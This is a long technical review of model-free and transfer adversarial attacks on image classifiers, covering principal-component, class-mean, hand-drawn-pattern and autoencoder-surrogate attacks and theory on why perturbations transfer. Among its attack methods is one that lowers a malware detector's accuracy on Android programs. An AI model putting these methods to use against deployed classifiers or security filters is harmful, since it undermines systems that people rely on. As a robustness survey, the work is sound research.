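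The abstract has no success rates or perturbation sizes and doesn't name the datasets, networks or defences, so these claims can't be checked from it. The comparison with other attacks is especially hard to interpret, because a new attack could be competitive with one existing attack and far behind another. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran four transfer attacks from four surrogates against ImageNet networks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The average success rate ranged from 29% to 89%. The strongest attack reached 65% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 89% with ResNet-152.

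If the reconstruction is right, the claim about defences can't hold for every defence. A classifier that discards the lowest components of an input before classifying it is immune to perturbations made only from those components. In the example with variances 4, 1 and 0.01, dropping the third component removes the entire perturbation and only 0.2% of the variance.

Later papers on similar attacks leave the 2020 principal component attack out of their main comparisons. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied a practical attack without access to the model, its training data or its outputs. Sun and colleagues credit Li, Guo and Chen with the first such attack, although three of the five people who wrote the principal component paper also co-wrote the paper by Sun and colleagues. They may have excluded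 the earlier method because it computed its components from the target's own training data, which attacks in this setting are not allowed to use.

### Pushing towards another class

*Sample Based Fast Adversarial Attack Method* (Wang, Gu and Hou, 2019) appeared a few months before the principal component attack. It combines PCA with an attack that Wang, Gu and Hou describe as purely based on data samples. They use PCA to find the key difference between two classes and turn it into a difference vector, then push the image along this vector towards the class they want the classifier to return. If any wrong class will do, they compute the smallest change needed for each wrong class and use the smallest of these.

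These attacks find the smallest change by bisection. Suppose the image starts at position 0 on the line and reaches the other class at position 1. The attacker tests position 0.5. If the label has changed there, the boundary is in the first half, and the attacker tests 0.25 next. Ten tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance. With ten classes, an attacker who will accept any wrong label has nine lines to search, which takes about 90 tests per image.

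Each test requires information about the label, and the abstract doesn't specify where that information comes from. It probably comes from the target classifier. If so, the attack gets only the direction from the data and still needs a model.

Wang and colleagues also use PCA, but their attack relies on a difference vector, which points from one class to another and so has a definite sign and mixture of components. The attacker needs labels to find this vector, and often has to take a longer step. In the two-input example, the difference vector runs along x₁, so at k = 10 the attacker needs a step ten times as long as a perpendicular one. At k = 0 the difference vector is better, because perpendicular steps have no effect.

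Wang and colleagues report that their attack produces adversarial samples comparable to those of classical attacks, but much faster. Unlike this attack, gradient attacks on photographs don't seem to move images towards the centre of another class. Mouton points out that such a step should run mostly along high-variance directions, and those directions contributed very little to the perturbations in Mouton's 12 networks.

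### A pattern drawn by hand

An attacker can also do without PCA. Qilong Zhang and colleagues, the 2022 group that compared the transfer attacks, set two conditions for a practical attack. It should be model-free, and it should also be data-free, meaning that it doesn't depend on the distribution of the training data. Their hybrid image transformation needs only the image to be attacked and a pattern p, which they draw with ordinary plotting software:

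x′ = clip(B(x) + p − B(p))

B blurs an image over a window of 17 × 17 pixels. B(x) keeps the smooth parts of the photograph, p − B(p) keeps the fine detail of the pattern, and clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The best pattern is a tile of concentric circles, repeated six times in each direction.

These attacks are designed to exploit networks' sensitivity to fine detail. In an early layer of Inception-v3, an image network from 2015, about three quarters of the feature maps responded more strongly to edges and textures than to plain areas. Replacing an image's fine detail should therefore disrupt most of what the later layers receive.

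Qilong Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that ten networks with ordinary training all classified correctly. The networks included VGG19 and MobileNet-v2. With an L-infinity limit of 25.5 out of 255, or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average success rate was 98.13%. With a limit of 16, it was 88.67%, about the same as the best of the transfer attacks. The first limit is large compared with the changes of up to 8 that the strictest adversarially trained network attacked by Sun and colleagues was trained to resist.

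The attack runs without a model, but its developers chose its design by testing options on the ten target networks. They compared circles with squares and diamonds, varied the number of tiles and the density of the circles, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. The choice of tiles alone raised the average success rate from 65% to 89% at a limit of 16. The reported averages are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be on new networks.

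With the default pattern and a limit of 10, nine other networks for recognising birds, cars and aircraft misclassified 39% of their test images on average, including images they would have got wrong without an attack. The 89% result used a higher limit, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the new networks.

The attack had mixed results against defended networks at a limit of 16. Three had been trained partly on perturbations made against other networks, and their error rates rose from between 1% and 3% to between 48% and 62%. Three others came from work on feature denoising, a defence that filters a network's internal signals. Their error rates rose only from 15% to 21%, from 12% to 16% and from 9% to 14%. Qilong Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences haven't achieved real security, but the attack had little effect on the second group. They also chose the tile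 size for both groups by testing on the defended networks.

This attack is relevant to the problem of the mixture because the specific pattern makes a large difference, even among perturbations that are all unusual for the data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so fine patterns have little variance, and the circles probably lie mostly along low-variance components, as does much of the fine detail in any other image. When Qilong Zhang and colleagues replaced the circles with the fine detail of four photographs, the success rate was between 26% and 39%. Noise with one random value for each row of pixels worked better than noise with a separate value for each pixel.

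The circles seem to work by imitating features that ResNet-152 learned from real images. Of the altered images that the network misclassified, 76% received the label "shower curtain", and some photographs of shower curtains contain similar repeating circles. Adding the circles therefore seems closer to adding evidence for another class than to moving the image off the data manifold in an arbitrary perpendicular direction.

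### Surrogates trained on a few images

Li, Guo and Chen's attack needs little data but still requires training a model. To perturb one photograph, the attacker collects at most 20 images from two classes, including the photograph. An ordinary classifier would memorise so few images, so the attacker trains an autoencoder instead. In the version that works best, the autoencoder must turn every image of the first class into one fixed image from that class, and every image of the second class into one fixed image from the second. This requires it to learn features that separate the classes. The attacker then uses the autoencoder's gradients to compute a perturbation and relies on it transferring to the target model.

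This takes up to 15,000 training steps for each surrogate. In a comparison by Qilong Zhang and colleagues, the success rate was 68.74% on eight of the ten ImageNet networks at a limit of 0.1, while their own attack averaged 97.8% on the same eight. Li, Guo and Chen also attacked a commercial celebrity-recognition service, using 10 face images per surrogate, and reduced its accuracy from 100% to 15.40%.

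Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs as a surrogate and attacked only its first layer. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the average accuracy of seven ordinary networks fell from 67% to 17%. Assuming the images these networks already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack fooled them on about 74% of the rest. A surrogate trained on a different collection of photographs worked just as well, reducing accuracy to 16%, but it was also a larger network. Early layers seem to depend little on which photographs a network learns from.

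The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 8 out of 255 from 42% to 26%. A surrogate trained on the full ImageNet training set and used in the usual way lowered it only to 38%, so more data and a better surrogate don't always make a stronger transfer attack. Both attacks were far from the worst case for this network, since a white-box attack of the same size lowered its accuracy to less than 1%.

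### Principal components of a model's gradients

Several attacks apply PCA, or the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD), to vectors from a model. These attacks resemble the principal component attack in name and mathematics, but they use information that the data don't contain.

The simplest version computes the input gradient at n images and scales each one to length 1, which gives g₁, …, gₙ. It then forms the matrix

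G = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the direction that the gradients of different images share most, which makes it a good universal perturbation. According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), one such attack from 2018 achieved state-of-the-art results on a variety of networks and datasets with this single direction. SVD-Universal belongs to the same family.

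PCA on the gradients and PCA on the data give very different results for a linear classifier with a weight of 0.2 on each of 2,500 perpendicular directions. The classifier's gradient is the same at every image, so the top eigenvector of G points along that gradient and contains the best mixture of the perpendicular directions. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but an attacker who has the model can check it. PCA on the data returns 2,500 directions tied at zero variance, so it can't identify that mixture.

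According to *Eigenpatches* (2023), an attacker using Energy Attack runs white-box attacks on a surrogate model and applies PCA to the resulting perturbations to learn their energy distribution. The attacker then samples small patches from that distribution and tiles them over the target image.

EigenBA, from *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black Box Models* (2022), starts from the Jacobian of a pretrained surrogate model. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to each input, and its leading right singular vectors are the input directions that change the outputs most. The attacker combines these directions with queries to the target model, because the surrogate never matches it exactly.

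In *QEBA* (2020), the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels and estimates the gradient from many queries close to the decision boundary. These estimates use most of the queries, and restricting the search to fewer dimensions reduces the number needed. One version takes those dimensions from the principal components of a reference model's gradients.

In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) looked for a set of directions that can produce adversarial perturbations for a whole dataset. They learn these directions by training against a network, not from the data alone. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that directions learned on one network also work on others, and they conclude that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. We would expect the directions to transfer if the data determined them, but similar architectures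 and training methods could also explain the transfer. Even if the data do determine the directions, a covariance matrix may not be enough to find them.

The table compares what the attacker needs for each of these attacks.

| Attack | Data | Surrogate or other model | Queries to the target | PCA or SVD of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component attack (2020) | a set of images, with labels if PCA runs on one class | none | none | the images |
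| Sample-based attack (2019) | labelled images from each class | none | probably, for the bisection | the images |
| Hybrid image transformation (2022) | only the image to attack | none | none | nothing |
| Autoencoder attack (2020) | up to 20 images from two classes | an autoencoder trained on them | none | nothing |
| First-layer attack (2022) | 1,000 images in the main test | a small network trained on them | none | nothing |
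| Gradient eigenvectors, including SVD-Universal | a sample of images | the target itself or a surrogate | none | the model's gradients |
| Energy Attack | images for attacking the surrogate | a trained surrogate | none to build the perturbation | finished perturbations |
| EigenBA (2022) | only the image to attack | a pretrained surrogate | yes, within a budget | the surrogate's Jacobian |
| QEBA (2020), PCA version | images for computing gradients | a reference model | many, labels only | the reference model's gradients |

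## Can the data alone show an attacker which way to push?

Principal component analysis gives an attacker a subspace, but an attack needs a single vector in it, so the attacker must choose how to combine the components and which sign to give the result. How much a poor choice weakens the attack depends on the number of dimensions. Whether the data can guide the choice depends on why classifiers are sensitive to changes perpendicular to the data manifold.

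### From a subspace to a vector

Suppose an attacker sets aside the first 300 principal components of CIFAR-10 and treats the other 2,772 as perpendicular to the data. One direction in that subspace changes the classifier's score fastest. The cosine of the angle between that direction and a random vector in the subspace is typically about 1/√2772, or 0.019, in magnitude. If the score is roughly linear, the random vector must be about 53 times as long to have the same effect. Half of random vectors also push the score the wrong way.

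Shamir and colleagues needed an average L2 size of 0.30 to fool their CIFAR-10 network using its gradient. A perturbation 53 times as large would have a size of about 16, which is too large to count as a small perturbation. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical photograph is only about 14 away from the average photograph. Drawing more random vectors hardly helps, because fewer than one in ten million has an alignment of even 0.1 with the gradient.

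Choosing the subspace well makes little difference. The PCA proportions that Li and colleagues measured for DenseNet give the typical alignment between its gradient and a random vector from each group of components:

| Random vector drawn from | Typical alignment with the DenseNet gradient |
|---|---|
| all 3,072 components | 0.018 |
| components 1–300 | 0.012 |
| components 301–800 | 0.022 |
| components 801–3,072 | 0.018 |

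A random mixture of the lowest-variance components is no better than random noise in all the pixels, while a random mixture of the middle components is about 20% better. Choosing the right vector within a group of components would help far more than choosing the right group.

A subspace can look promising because its fooling rate is usually measured as if the attacker could find the best vector in it. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* defines this rate as the share of inputs that at least one perturbation in the subspace, of the allowed size, can push across the decision boundary. A subspace doesn't have to come from PCA to have a high fooling rate. By a lemma in the same paper, a random subspace with 2,772 of the 3,072 dimensions has at least a 95% chance of containing at least 90% of the gradient's length.

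Attackers often find which way to push an input by querying the target model. SimBA, a query attack on ImageNet networks, changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen input values out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. Choosing the values at random works because the attack uses the model's outputs to guide the changes.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) showed that only a few directions matter for a single image. Near an image, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is a multiple of the difference between two rows of the network's Jacobian, which has one row per class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this perturbation lies in a space of at most ten dimensions. But these dimensions depend on the model and vary from image to image. The paper's attack approximates them with gradients from a reference model, but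 must still query the target model to search the resulting subspace.

In an idealised case where one class evenly fills a bounded region, the attacker can choose a direction at random. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the outermost 0.1% of the radius contains 95% of the volume, so a short step in almost any direction takes most points outside. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* proves that a random vector about √d times shorter than a typical input, where d is the number of input dimensions, fools a classifier in this case on nearly all inputs. Photographs near a thin surface don't fill a region in this way, and random noise of that size usually has little effect on networks.

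### What independently trained networks share

In the two-input classifier with the score x₁ + k·x₂, an attacker can't learn the sign of k from the data if k is left over from random starting weights, as in the two-layer ReLU proof. Two networks trained on the same points could have k = 10 and k = −10. Moving the point (1, 0) down by 0.2 then makes the first network misclassify it and the second more confident.

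If leftover weights were the only reason perpendicular perturbations work, those made from one network's gradient wouldn't transfer to a network with different starting weights. There are thousands of perpendicular directions, so such a perturbation would be about as useful against the second network as a random one.

Yet many perturbations do transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared the decision boundaries of two neural networks trained on MNIST. The first network's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 away along an adversarial direction computed from that network. The second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 nearer or farther in the same direction. If the networks had independent random weights in all 784 inputs, the second boundary would typically be about 28 times as far away as the first, or in the opposite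 direction.

Tramèr and colleagues also searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that all fool the same network. If the score is linear and a perturbation along the gradient needs length 1 to reach the boundary, then an attacker who is allowed length s can reach it with up to s² mutually perpendicular perturbations, given enough input dimensions. This is the same arithmetic as before, where all 2,772 directions can be used at length 53.

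With an L2 limit of 5, they found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected MNIST network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions they found fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The mixtures presumably had mostly positive weights, because reversing a vector reverses its effect on a linear score. Two convolutional networks shared only about two directions on average.

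An attacker can sometimes pick a vector almost at random from a subspace and still fool the model. But Tramèr and colleagues built their subspace around a model's gradient, so that each direction points partly along that gradient. Low-variance principal components don't have this property. For a model-free attack to work, the data themselves must contain whatever makes the gradients of different networks similar.

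### Weak features that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the data can show an attacker which way to push. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst small perturbation of every input. A useful feature that isn't robust helps a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label using small perturbations.

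To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, computed a small perturbation that made the network predict that class, and labelled the perturbed image with it. A perturbed photograph of a cat might still look like a cat but have the label "dog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set.

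| Training images and labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed images, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the experiment with random targets, part of the 63.3% could come from traces of the target class's visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that these do give a little accuracy. Such traces can't explain the result with fixed targets. If every cat has the label "dog", a network that learns from visible shapes will call cats dogs in the test too, and its accuracy should be close to zero.

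Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the class in unperturbed photographs. In a second experiment, they changed the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a considerably more robust network. If changing the data alone has this effect, random starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

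If weak features like these exist, an attacker can learn from labelled data which way to push along each component and how to combine the components. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate their theory with normally distributed classes of the kind Xiao and colleagues also analysed. For these classes, the best classifier weights each component by its class mean divided by its variance within a class.

Suppose two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the classes have means of (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05). The weights are then 1 and 5. From the mean of the first class, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.25, and 96% of its squared length lies along the low-variance component. The attacker knows to move down along that component because the first class has a slightly higher mean there. 100 labelled images from each class are enough to find the sign of the difference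 between the means, since the difference is about seven times its standard error.

### A dispute about the relabelled images

The two-input classifier's score, x₁ + k·x₂, meets the definition of a useful but non-robust feature, even though it contains no weak feature. The input x₁ is useful and robust, while x₂ carries no information about the class. At k = 10, the score predicts every label correctly, but a small change in x₂ reverses its prediction. Ilyas and colleagues, citing Goh, acknowledge that their definition admits such combinations. They reply that a network trained on relabelled images would not generalise if its features were combinations like this.

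That reply holds for a linear classifier. The attacker moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.2) and labels it −1, then moves (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.2) and labels it 1. Training a new linear classifier from zero weights on these two points gives weights proportional to (−1, 0.2). The new classifier gets both original points wrong.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that doesn't require weak features. They simplify the experiment to two classes, cats and guacamole. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamole up by 2ε, and the labels are swapped.

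The second network has to put the lowered cats, now labelled guacamole, on the guacamole side of its boundary. If it uses shallow dimples again, the boundary will pass ε above them, which is ε below their original position. The unperturbed cats are then on the cat side, and the same reasoning applies to the guacamole images. The second network classifies the original images correctly because its boundary is nearly the same as the first network's.

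In this account, the second network learns from the relabelled images that up means cat, but the first network may have set that direction arbitrarily. The experiment would then show that perturbations carry information from one network to another, but not that an attacker could have found the direction in the original photographs. The argument, which Shamir and colleagues illustrate with a schematic drawing, depends on the second network forming dimples where a linear classifier would learn the visible shapes.

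They call the two explanations "complementary rather than contradictory" and associate non-robust features with off-manifold dimensions. But the difference matters to someone attacking without a model, because labelled data can reveal a weak feature that predicts the class, though not an arbitrary choice between up and down.

The best evidence for weak features is that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. If each network's adversarial direction were unrelated to the others', a perturbation made against one network would often make another more confident in the correct class. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help to explain it. A shared shape would explain why networks have the same perpendicular subspace, but not why their adversarial directions within it would be similar.

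Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned more from images perturbed against a ResNet-50 were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by its perturbations. Shared weak features would explain this, though similar architectures might also learn the same patterns for other reasons. Preetum Nakkiran has constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and a network can't learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial perturbations can have other causes, so the data may reveal only some of the directions to which a network is sensitive.

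### Shifting by the difference between class means

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled data is to subtract the mean of one class from the mean of the other. Tramèr and colleagues define

δ = ½ · (mean of class 1 − mean of class −1)

and add the perturbation

r = −ε · y · δ/‖δ‖

to an input with label y. This moves every input towards the mean of the other class by an L2 distance of ε, and computing r takes no model.

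The attack fools a linear classifier if its weight vector points at least partly along δ and ε is large enough. On average, ε has to be about ‖δ‖, half the distance between the means. For other models, Tramèr and colleagues treat everything before the last layer as a function φ that turns an input into a list of features. The last layer is a linear classifier on these features. They prove that the perturbation fools the model with a probability above zero under two conditions:

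- The last layer's weight vector must have a clearly positive alignment Δ with the difference between the class means in feature space, and Δ must be much larger than the model's error rate.
- The perturbation must move the features mainly along that difference and not sideways.

To make the second condition precise, let a be the average distance moved towards the other class and b the average distance moved sideways, both in units of half the distance between the class means in feature space. The condition is

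a ≥ 1 + b · (1 − Δ)/Δ

With Δ = 0.5, a perturbation that moves the features sideways by 0.4 has to move them towards the other class by at least 1.4. The guarantee is weak because a probability above zero could mean very few errors.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, with ε = 4:

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Alignment Δ | Meets the second condition |
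|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

All quadratic models use the same φ, made up of pixels and products of pixels, and every one that Tramèr and colleagues found without the necessary alignment had low accuracy. Any accurate quadratic model for this task, not only the one they trained, is therefore vulnerable to the same shift. A neural network learns its own φ, so each network needs a separate check.

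The perturbations have an L2 size of 4, more than twice the 1.64 that was enough to reach the MNIST network's boundary in the comparison of boundaries. The digits are still easy to recognise, but some show a faint trace of the other digit. A version of the attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, tested on all ten digits, reduced accuracy to between 2% (for a linear model) and 66% (for a convolutional network).

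The method also works on data that aren't images. DREBIN is a collection of Android programs, each described by which features are present or absent. Shifting a program's features towards the mean of the other class and rounding changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average. This lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear malware detector and to 72% for a neural network.

The class-mean attack succeeds by pushing the input towards another class instead of away from the data, which is the idea behind the principal component attack.

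Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which attacks based on class means fail and adversarial examples don't transfer between models. They added coloured values to two pixels at the centre of each digit. The two values have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern, so it still relies on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the class from the sign of the product.

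Before this change, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the linear and quadratic models. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one had no effect on the other. The attacker had to combine two perturbations to fool both.

If each pair of signs is equally common within its class, both artificial pixels have a mean of zero in both classes. The two pixels are also uncorrelated when the classes are combined, so neither the class means nor PCA on the whole dataset reveals the pattern. Separate covariance matrices for 3s and 7s would reveal it, because the two pixels vary in opposite directions among 3s and together among 7s. The data contain the pattern, but an attacker has to know which calculation to use to find it. For photographs, the useful patterns may be far more complicated than a product of two pixels.

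### A direction that works against every linear separator

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove a stronger result for linear classifiers. The max-margin classifier leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest training points. Its weight vector w* points in an adversarial direction for every linear classifier that separates the same training points.

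The proof is short. The vector w* is a weighted sum of the training inputs,

w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

where no αᵢ is negative and the sum of αᵢyᵢ is zero. Suppose another classifier with weights w and offset b gets every training point right, so that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is always positive. Then

w·w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

The offset can be added because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. Moving against w* therefore lowers the score of every classifier that separates the data, and a long enough step changes the label.

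In the two-input example, w* is (1, 0), and a step of just over 1 along x₁ fools the classifier for every k. The best direction for one classifier doesn't work for every k. For example, moving the point (1, 0) along the gradient of x₁ + 10x₂ towards that classifier's boundary takes it further from the boundary of x₁ − 10x₂.

At k = 10 or k = −10, the guaranteed direction w* requires a step ten times as long as a perpendicular step with the right sign. Like the weights of Tanay and Griffin's SVMs, w* has no part perpendicular to a flat manifold containing the data, so the guaranteed direction is never one of the perpendicular directions that the principal component attack relies on.

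Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points from the same source. With a probability of at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction works against both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n·ln n)

points in each sample. Here ρ is the largest share of training points that a classifier may fail to label correctly with a score of at least 1, B limits the length of the weight vector, and R limits the length of the inputs. For n = 10,000, ρ = 5% and BR = 10, this is at least 5,786 points. The proof takes the max-margin direction of a set of points that both classifiers get right, so an attacker with no access to either would have to guess which points those are.

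For neural networks, the paper's guarantee covers only two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are never negative, and only inputs from one class. The paper also shows that this direction works against linear classifiers, but the direction used for linear classifiers may not work against the ReLU networks.

### When class means give small perturbations

Directions computed from class means don't always require large steps. Suppose the data form K tight clusters whose means are perpendicular to one another and have length L, with half the clusters in each class. The max-margin linear classifier has the weights

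w = (1/L²) · Σ_q y_q μ_q

where μ_q is the mean of cluster q and y_q is its label. Every cluster mean has a score of 1 or −1, and w has length √K/L, so the boundary is only L/√K away. With 100 clusters, this is a tenth of L, although the nearest mean of the other class is 1.4L away.

The difference between the two class means points in exactly the same direction as w. An attacker can compute this direction from labelled data and use it against any linear classifier that separates the clusters. For a point at a cluster's mean, only 1% of the perturbation's squared length lies along that mean. The rest lies along the means of the other 99 clusters, directions in which points in its own cluster hardly vary. So the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the variation within each cluster, but not to the variation across the dataset.

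These data also allow a much more robust classifier, which returns the label of the nearest cluster mean. Its boundary is about 0.7L away, seven times as far.

A similar direction can exist for neural networks. A proof in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) writes the incoming weights of neuron j in a ReLU network as a weighted sum of training inputs from several clusters:

wⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ λᵢyᵢφ′ᵢⱼxᵢ

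Here vⱼ is the neuron's output weight, λᵢ measures how much training input i contributes, and φ′ᵢⱼ is zero if the neuron is inactive on that input. The random starting weights don't appear in the formula.

If the clusters are tight and their means nearly perpendicular, the formula suggests a universal perturbation for each class. Adding a multiple of Σ y_q μ_q to an input raises the signal to neurons with positive output weights and lowers the signal to those with negative ones. Both changes raise the network's score or leave it unchanged. Subtracting the same vector lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. The attacker needs the cluster means and their labels, not the network's weights. But this argument requires the formula to hold closely, and it may not if ordinary training stops while the random starting weights still matter.

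### Do perpendicular directions help transfer or hinder it?

The argument behind the principal component attack implies that perturbations transfer because they are perpendicular to data that all the classifiers share. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) argues almost the opposite. In its account, repeated gradient steps accumulate perpendicular components that exploit peculiarities of the surrogate model. Decision boundaries agree near the manifold but differ away from it, so these components fool the surrogate but not the target.

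Their method changes an ordinary transfer attack in two ways. It removes what they regard as off-manifold detail from the perturbed image before the surrogate evaluates it, an operation they call anchoring. It also learns a starting perturbation that works across slightly altered copies of the surrogate, so that the attack doesn't depend on a single decision boundary.

Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack 12 other networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 0.03. Across 16 combinations of existing attacks, their method raised the average success rate from 22.52% to 39.28%. Results for PGD show how much each change contributes:

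| Attack | Six ordinary convolutional networks | Three defended networks | Three transformer-based networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.22% | 8.48% | 8.01% | 15.24% |
| with anchoring only | 29.24% | 12.67% | 9.67% | 20.21% |
| with the learned start only | 30.82% | 10.11% | 8.40% | 20.04% |
| with both | 43.42% | 15.46% | 12.06% | 28.59% |

Anchoring alone adds 5 percentage points, about the same as the learned start alone. Together they add 13, which means that much of the gain depends on using both.

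The results are weak evidence about perpendicular directions, because anchoring normally consists only of resizing the image. Resizing suppresses fine detail, and this suppression may help transfer whether or not the detail is perpendicular to the manifold. The attack also takes the sign of each gradient entry, which can put fine detail back into the perturbation. Replacing resizing with an image-generating model that is closer to a projection onto the manifold added another 4 to 5 points in some cases. This fits the explanation better, but it still compares whole methods and doesn't separate the tangent and perpendicular parts of a perturbation.

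Both views could be partly right. Networks trained on the same data can all be vulnerable to perpendicular perturbations, but to different ones, as the classifiers with k = 10 and k = −10 are. So we can't tell whether a perturbation will transfer just from knowing that it is perpendicular.

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, published in 2023, identify a condition under which off-manifold perturbations do transfer. They model a classifier as the product of two functions. One gives a positive score near one class and a negative score near the other. The second depends only on the distance D from the shape that the classifier has learned for the data:

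φ = (r − D)/(r + D)

φ is 1 on the learned shape, which leaves the score unchanged. It is zero at a distance of r from the shape and negative beyond that, which reverses the label.

If the surrogate and the target have both learned the true manifold as their shape, with the same r, every adversarial example for the surrogate also fools the target at all inputs in the regions the surrogate has learned to classify, including any it mislabels. Chen and Liu prove that perturbations at many inputs don't transfer if the two classifiers instead use functions that prevent errors directly above the regions they have learned. In their theory, transfer therefore depends on what the networks have learned about the surroundings of the data, not just on perpendicularity.

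The first result would favour a model-free attack if real classifiers behaved like the model. On a line of data, moving up or down by more than r would reverse the label, so the attacker wouldn't need to know a sign or mixture. But random noise would also work, because it is nearly perpendicular to the data. If r were 0.3 for CIFAR-10, noise that typically changed each input number by slightly more than 0.005 would reverse almost every label. Tramèr and colleagues found instead that MNIST boundaries are farther away in random directions than in adversarial ones.

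Chen and Liu can only partly extend their result to ReLU networks. They approximate each classifier with a network whose score differs from the original by at most 0.1. If the target gives an unperturbed input a score of 1, their bound allows a score of up to 0.26 after the perturbation. The perturbation then always reduces the network's confidence but may not change its label.

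## Could one such attack threaten every classifier?

A model-free attacker must choose a sign and a mixture before knowing which classifier the attack will be used against. Any single attack will therefore leave some accurate classifiers unaffected, however cleverly the attacker uses the data.

### A fixed rule against the correct labels

Suppose the attack is a rule a that turns an image x into a(x), and h is the correct labelling rule, which gives every image its true class whether or not someone has altered it. An adversarial perturbation leaves the true class the same, so

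h(a(x)) = h(x)

for every x. The rule h makes no errors on ordinary images and none on attacked ones, so a doesn't defeat every accurate classifier. This holds even if a uses labels, random numbers or principal components. However, the argument doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier that behaves like h, and a could still fool every classifier in use today.

The argument fails if the attack can change the true class. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) consider pairs of images, one from each class, that an attacker can move to the same point. Any classifier then gets at most one image in each pair right. If each class has ten images and the attacker can form at most two such pairs without reusing an image, every classifier makes at least 2 errors in 20, or 10%. They prove that some classifier achieves the minimum error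 rate set by the largest possible number of pairs.

When two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix, the best attack moves every image in a class by the same vector z towards the other class. An attacker can compute z from the data alone. Suppose there is one input, the means are 1 and −1, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The shift makes the images ambiguous, so the error rate of even the best possible classifier rises from 2.3% without an attack to 16% after a shift of 0.5, and to 50% after a shift of 1, when the two classes coincide.

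The best shift within the size limit minimises

Σᵢ (μᵢ − zᵢ)² / λᵢ

where λᵢ is the variance within a class along component i. If the class means don't differ along a component, μᵢ is zero and the best zᵢ is also zero, however small the variance. So the strongest fixed attack on this kind of data ignores low-variance components unless they help to predict the class.

Other researchers have also derived limits that apply to all classifiers. The limits in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) depend on the geometry of the class distributions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers more than two classes and other measures of error.

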